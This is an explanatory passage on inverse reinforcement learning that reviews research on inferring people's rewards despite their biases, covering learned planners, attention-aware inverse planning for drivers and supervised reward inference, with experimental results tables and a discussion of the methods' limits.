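Armstrong and Mindermann leave open the possibility that inference can work. People often agree about what others want and when others are acting irrationally, so they must share assumptions that do not come from observation alone. A few such assumptions might be enough for a machine too.

Even very weak assumptions about the demonstrator exclude the absurd pairs of planner and reward. If people do better than chance at achieving their own goals, they can't have a planner that always does the worst thing, or a zero reward, under which nobody can do better than chance. A reward of 1 for each observed action is still possible, because the agent achieves it perfectly. But a reward of this kind, such as one for turning left, fails if it must also explain the agent's behaviour after the food has moved.

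None of this determines whether the student underestimates how long writing takes or enjoys writing at night. Either kind of student would do better than chance at achieving their goals. Assuming that people are close to optimal would favour the second explanation, because it involves no mistake. Distinguishing a bias from an unusual preference requires information about how this student, or similar people, plan.

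If the demonstrator's bias is known, its behaviour can be more informative than a rational agent's. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example in which a rational agent near a hole moves away from it whatever its preferences, so the move reveals nothing about them. An over-optimistic agent takes the risk and heads for the larger of two rewards, which shows which one it prefers. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) reports that in the experiments in *Human irrationality*, wrong models could cause large errors in the reward, but the errors shrank as the models improved, so improving a model is worthwhile even if it remains imperfect.

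### Learning biases from tasks with known rewards

If a researcher knows what someone wants in some tasks, their behaviour in those tasks reveals how they plan. A single such task can exclude the anti-rational planner. Shah and colleagues use many tasks to learn the planner in detail:

1. In 7,000 grids with known rewards, train a neural network to predict the demonstrator's policy from the grid and the reward.
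2. Freeze the network. In 1,000 other grids, adjust the unknown rewards until the predicted policies match the observed ones.

Their other method needs no known rewards but assumes that the demonstrator is close to optimal. It first trains the network on simulated optimal agents, then adjusts the network and the rewards together to fit the demonstrator.

The tests used 12 kinds of simulated demonstrator on 14 × 14 grids with seven rewarding or harmful squares. Some demonstrators gave in to nearby temptations, looked only a few steps ahead, or misjudged the risk of slipping, and half of them also made random errors. The table shows the return from planning with the inferred reward, as a percentage of the best possible. In the last column, an exact planner that assumes near-optimal behaviour replaces the network.

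| Demonstrator | Assumed optimal | Assumed Boltzmann | Learned, known rewards | Learned, no known rewards | Exact planner |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Optimal | 87.3 | 73.9 | 86.9 | 88.5 | 98.1 |
| Gives in to temptation | 86.4 | 74.4 | 91.1 | 87.5 | 96.1 |
| Overconfident | 87.5 | 70.7 | 82.1 | 86.7 | 97.5 |
| Random errors only | 8.5 | 90.7 | 91.4 | 91.3 | 8.7 |
| Temptation and random errors | 52.8 | 77.3 | 98.5 | 75.8 | 47.7 |
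| Overconfidence and random errors | 7.0 | 84.1 | 79.2 | 86.3 | 8.7 |
| Average of all 12 | 67.0 | 79.7 | 89.5 | 86.4 | 71.9 |

The results agree with the theorems. Assuming strict optimality failed badly on some demonstrators who made random errors, while the Boltzmann assumption never gave a score below 70%. Learning the planner from known rewards gave a higher score still on average.

Shah and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the inaccuracy of the network outweighs the benefit of learning biases, because with an optimal demonstrator the exact planner scored 98.1% and their learned planner scored 86.9%. Their conclusion holds for demonstrators without random errors, even biased ones. Across all 12 demonstrators, however, the learned planner was clearly better than the exact one, though an exact planner that allowed for the right amount of noise might have beaten both. The test was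 also lenient, because an agent that knows the best square can go there and stay, and many errors in the reward for other squares then do not lower its score.

The method without known rewards depended heavily on its initial training. When the researchers skipped it, the return fell from 86.4% to 2.6%, because nothing started the network near competent planning and the method could not separate the demonstrator's goals from mistakes.

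Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, apply the idea to one kind of bias. They assume that drivers plan a route using only the objects they attend to. Attending to each object takes a small mental effort, and a driver may also habitually notice or ignore certain kinds of object. In a simple driving grid, reaching the goal adds 100 to the reward, hitting a traffic cone subtracts 10 and hitting a parked car subtracts 100. Ice doesn't change the reward directly, but a car on it slips sideways 40% of the time.

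A driver who ignores ice may cross a patch of it beside parked cars. A method that assumes full attention has to explain this through the reward, for example by inferring that the driver hardly minds a collision. Banerjee and colleagues instead fix the reward and find the habits that make the observed routes most probable. They simulated 1,000 drivers with different combinations of three habits and recorded 125 trips by each. Their estimates were more accurate for the habit of ignoring cones than for the habit of ignoring parked cars, because parked cars matter so much to the plan that drivers attend to them anyway. The most dangerous biases may therefore be among the hardest to measure from ordinary behaviour.

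Another experiment applied the method to road scenes from the Waymo Open Dataset. The drivers were again simulated, so the result shows that the method can handle realistic scenes but not that it describes human attention.

### Supervised Reward Inference

In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) skip the planner and train a network to predict the reward directly from behaviour. For each training task, the network receives demonstrations and a set of states labelled with their true rewards. One part summarises the demonstrations, and another combines this summary with a state to predict the state's reward. Training minimises the squared error of the predictions. For a new task, the network needs only demonstrations, and ordinary reinforcement learning then finds a policy for the predicted reward.

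The demonstrations do not have to be attempts at the task. If the demonstrators in the training data always stop 10 cm to the left of the goal, the network can learn to place the goal 10 cm to the right of where they stop, without any explanation of why they stop short.

Schwarzer and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the predictions approach the average reward given the demonstrations and the resulting policies approach the best expected return. This extends Ramachandran and Amir's theorem on average rewards. The proof assumes that the true reward is continuous, the network can represent the average and finds the best fit, and the labelled states cover the whole environment. Its most important assumption is that demonstrations of new tasks come from the same distribution as those in training.

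The main tests used a simulated robot arm that had to reach a point or pick up an object and place it there. Each training task had 100 demonstrations. In the hardest set of demonstrations, the arm circled around a wrong position. A score of 1 means the policy reached the goal, and 0 means it got no closer than at the start.

| Training tasks | Labels per task | Reaching | Picking and placing |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
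| 80 | 100 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| 80 | 1,000 | 0.79 | 0.27 |
| 80 | 10,000 | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| 320 | 100 | 0.78 | 0.22 |
| 320 | 1,000 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| 320 | 10,000 | 0.89 | 0.71 |
| 1,280 | 100 | 0.86 | 0.61 |
| 1,280 | 1,000 | 0.92 | 0.72 |
| 1,280 | 10,000 | 0.93 | 0.78 |

Policies trained on the true reward scored 0.96 and 0.90. Three imitation methods scored zero or less, as expected, because they copy an arm that circles the wrong place. Adding tasks usually helped more than adding labels to the same tasks. For reaching, 320 tasks with 100 labels each did about as well as 80 tasks with 1,000 each, despite using less than half as many labels in total.

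Picking and placing needed far more data, partly because its reward jumps when the object reaches the goal, which also breaks the proof's assumption of a continuous reward. When the labelled states did not cover everything the policy might explore, the agent sometimes found states with wrongly high predicted rewards. Predicting the goal's position instead avoided this problem and scored 0.76 with only 80 tasks, but it relied on an existing policy for moving an object to any goal.

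In another test, the method scored 0.82 on picking and placing when the demonstrations were only gestures in which the arm reached towards the goal without touching the object. For all 12 kinds of demonstrator on Shah and colleagues' grids, a version of the method that received the demonstrator's full policy did at least as well as their method with known rewards.

### What known rewards cannot guarantee

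Both approaches assume that people act in new tasks as they did in the tasks with known rewards. If a demonstrator in a new task stops 10 cm to the right of the goal, the network above places the goal 20 cm too far to the right, whereas taking the behaviour at face value would give an error of 10 cm. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is strong, because people have different habits in different kinds of task.

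People also improve with practice. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that earlier methods for learning how a person is suboptimal treat that person's policy as fixed. Correcting for a bias measured when someone was a beginner would be wrong once they have learned the task.

The rewards in the training tasks must also include everything the demonstrators care about. In these experiments they did, because the researchers programmed the demonstrators. With people, a researcher may know the goal they were given but not what else they care about. Suppose volunteers in a driving study must reach an address as fast as possible, but they slow down near schools because they care about children's safety. If the known reward includes only speed, the method treats the slowing down as a bias. When it later infers what the same people want on their own journeys, it corrects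 for that bias and removes their concern for safety from the reward.
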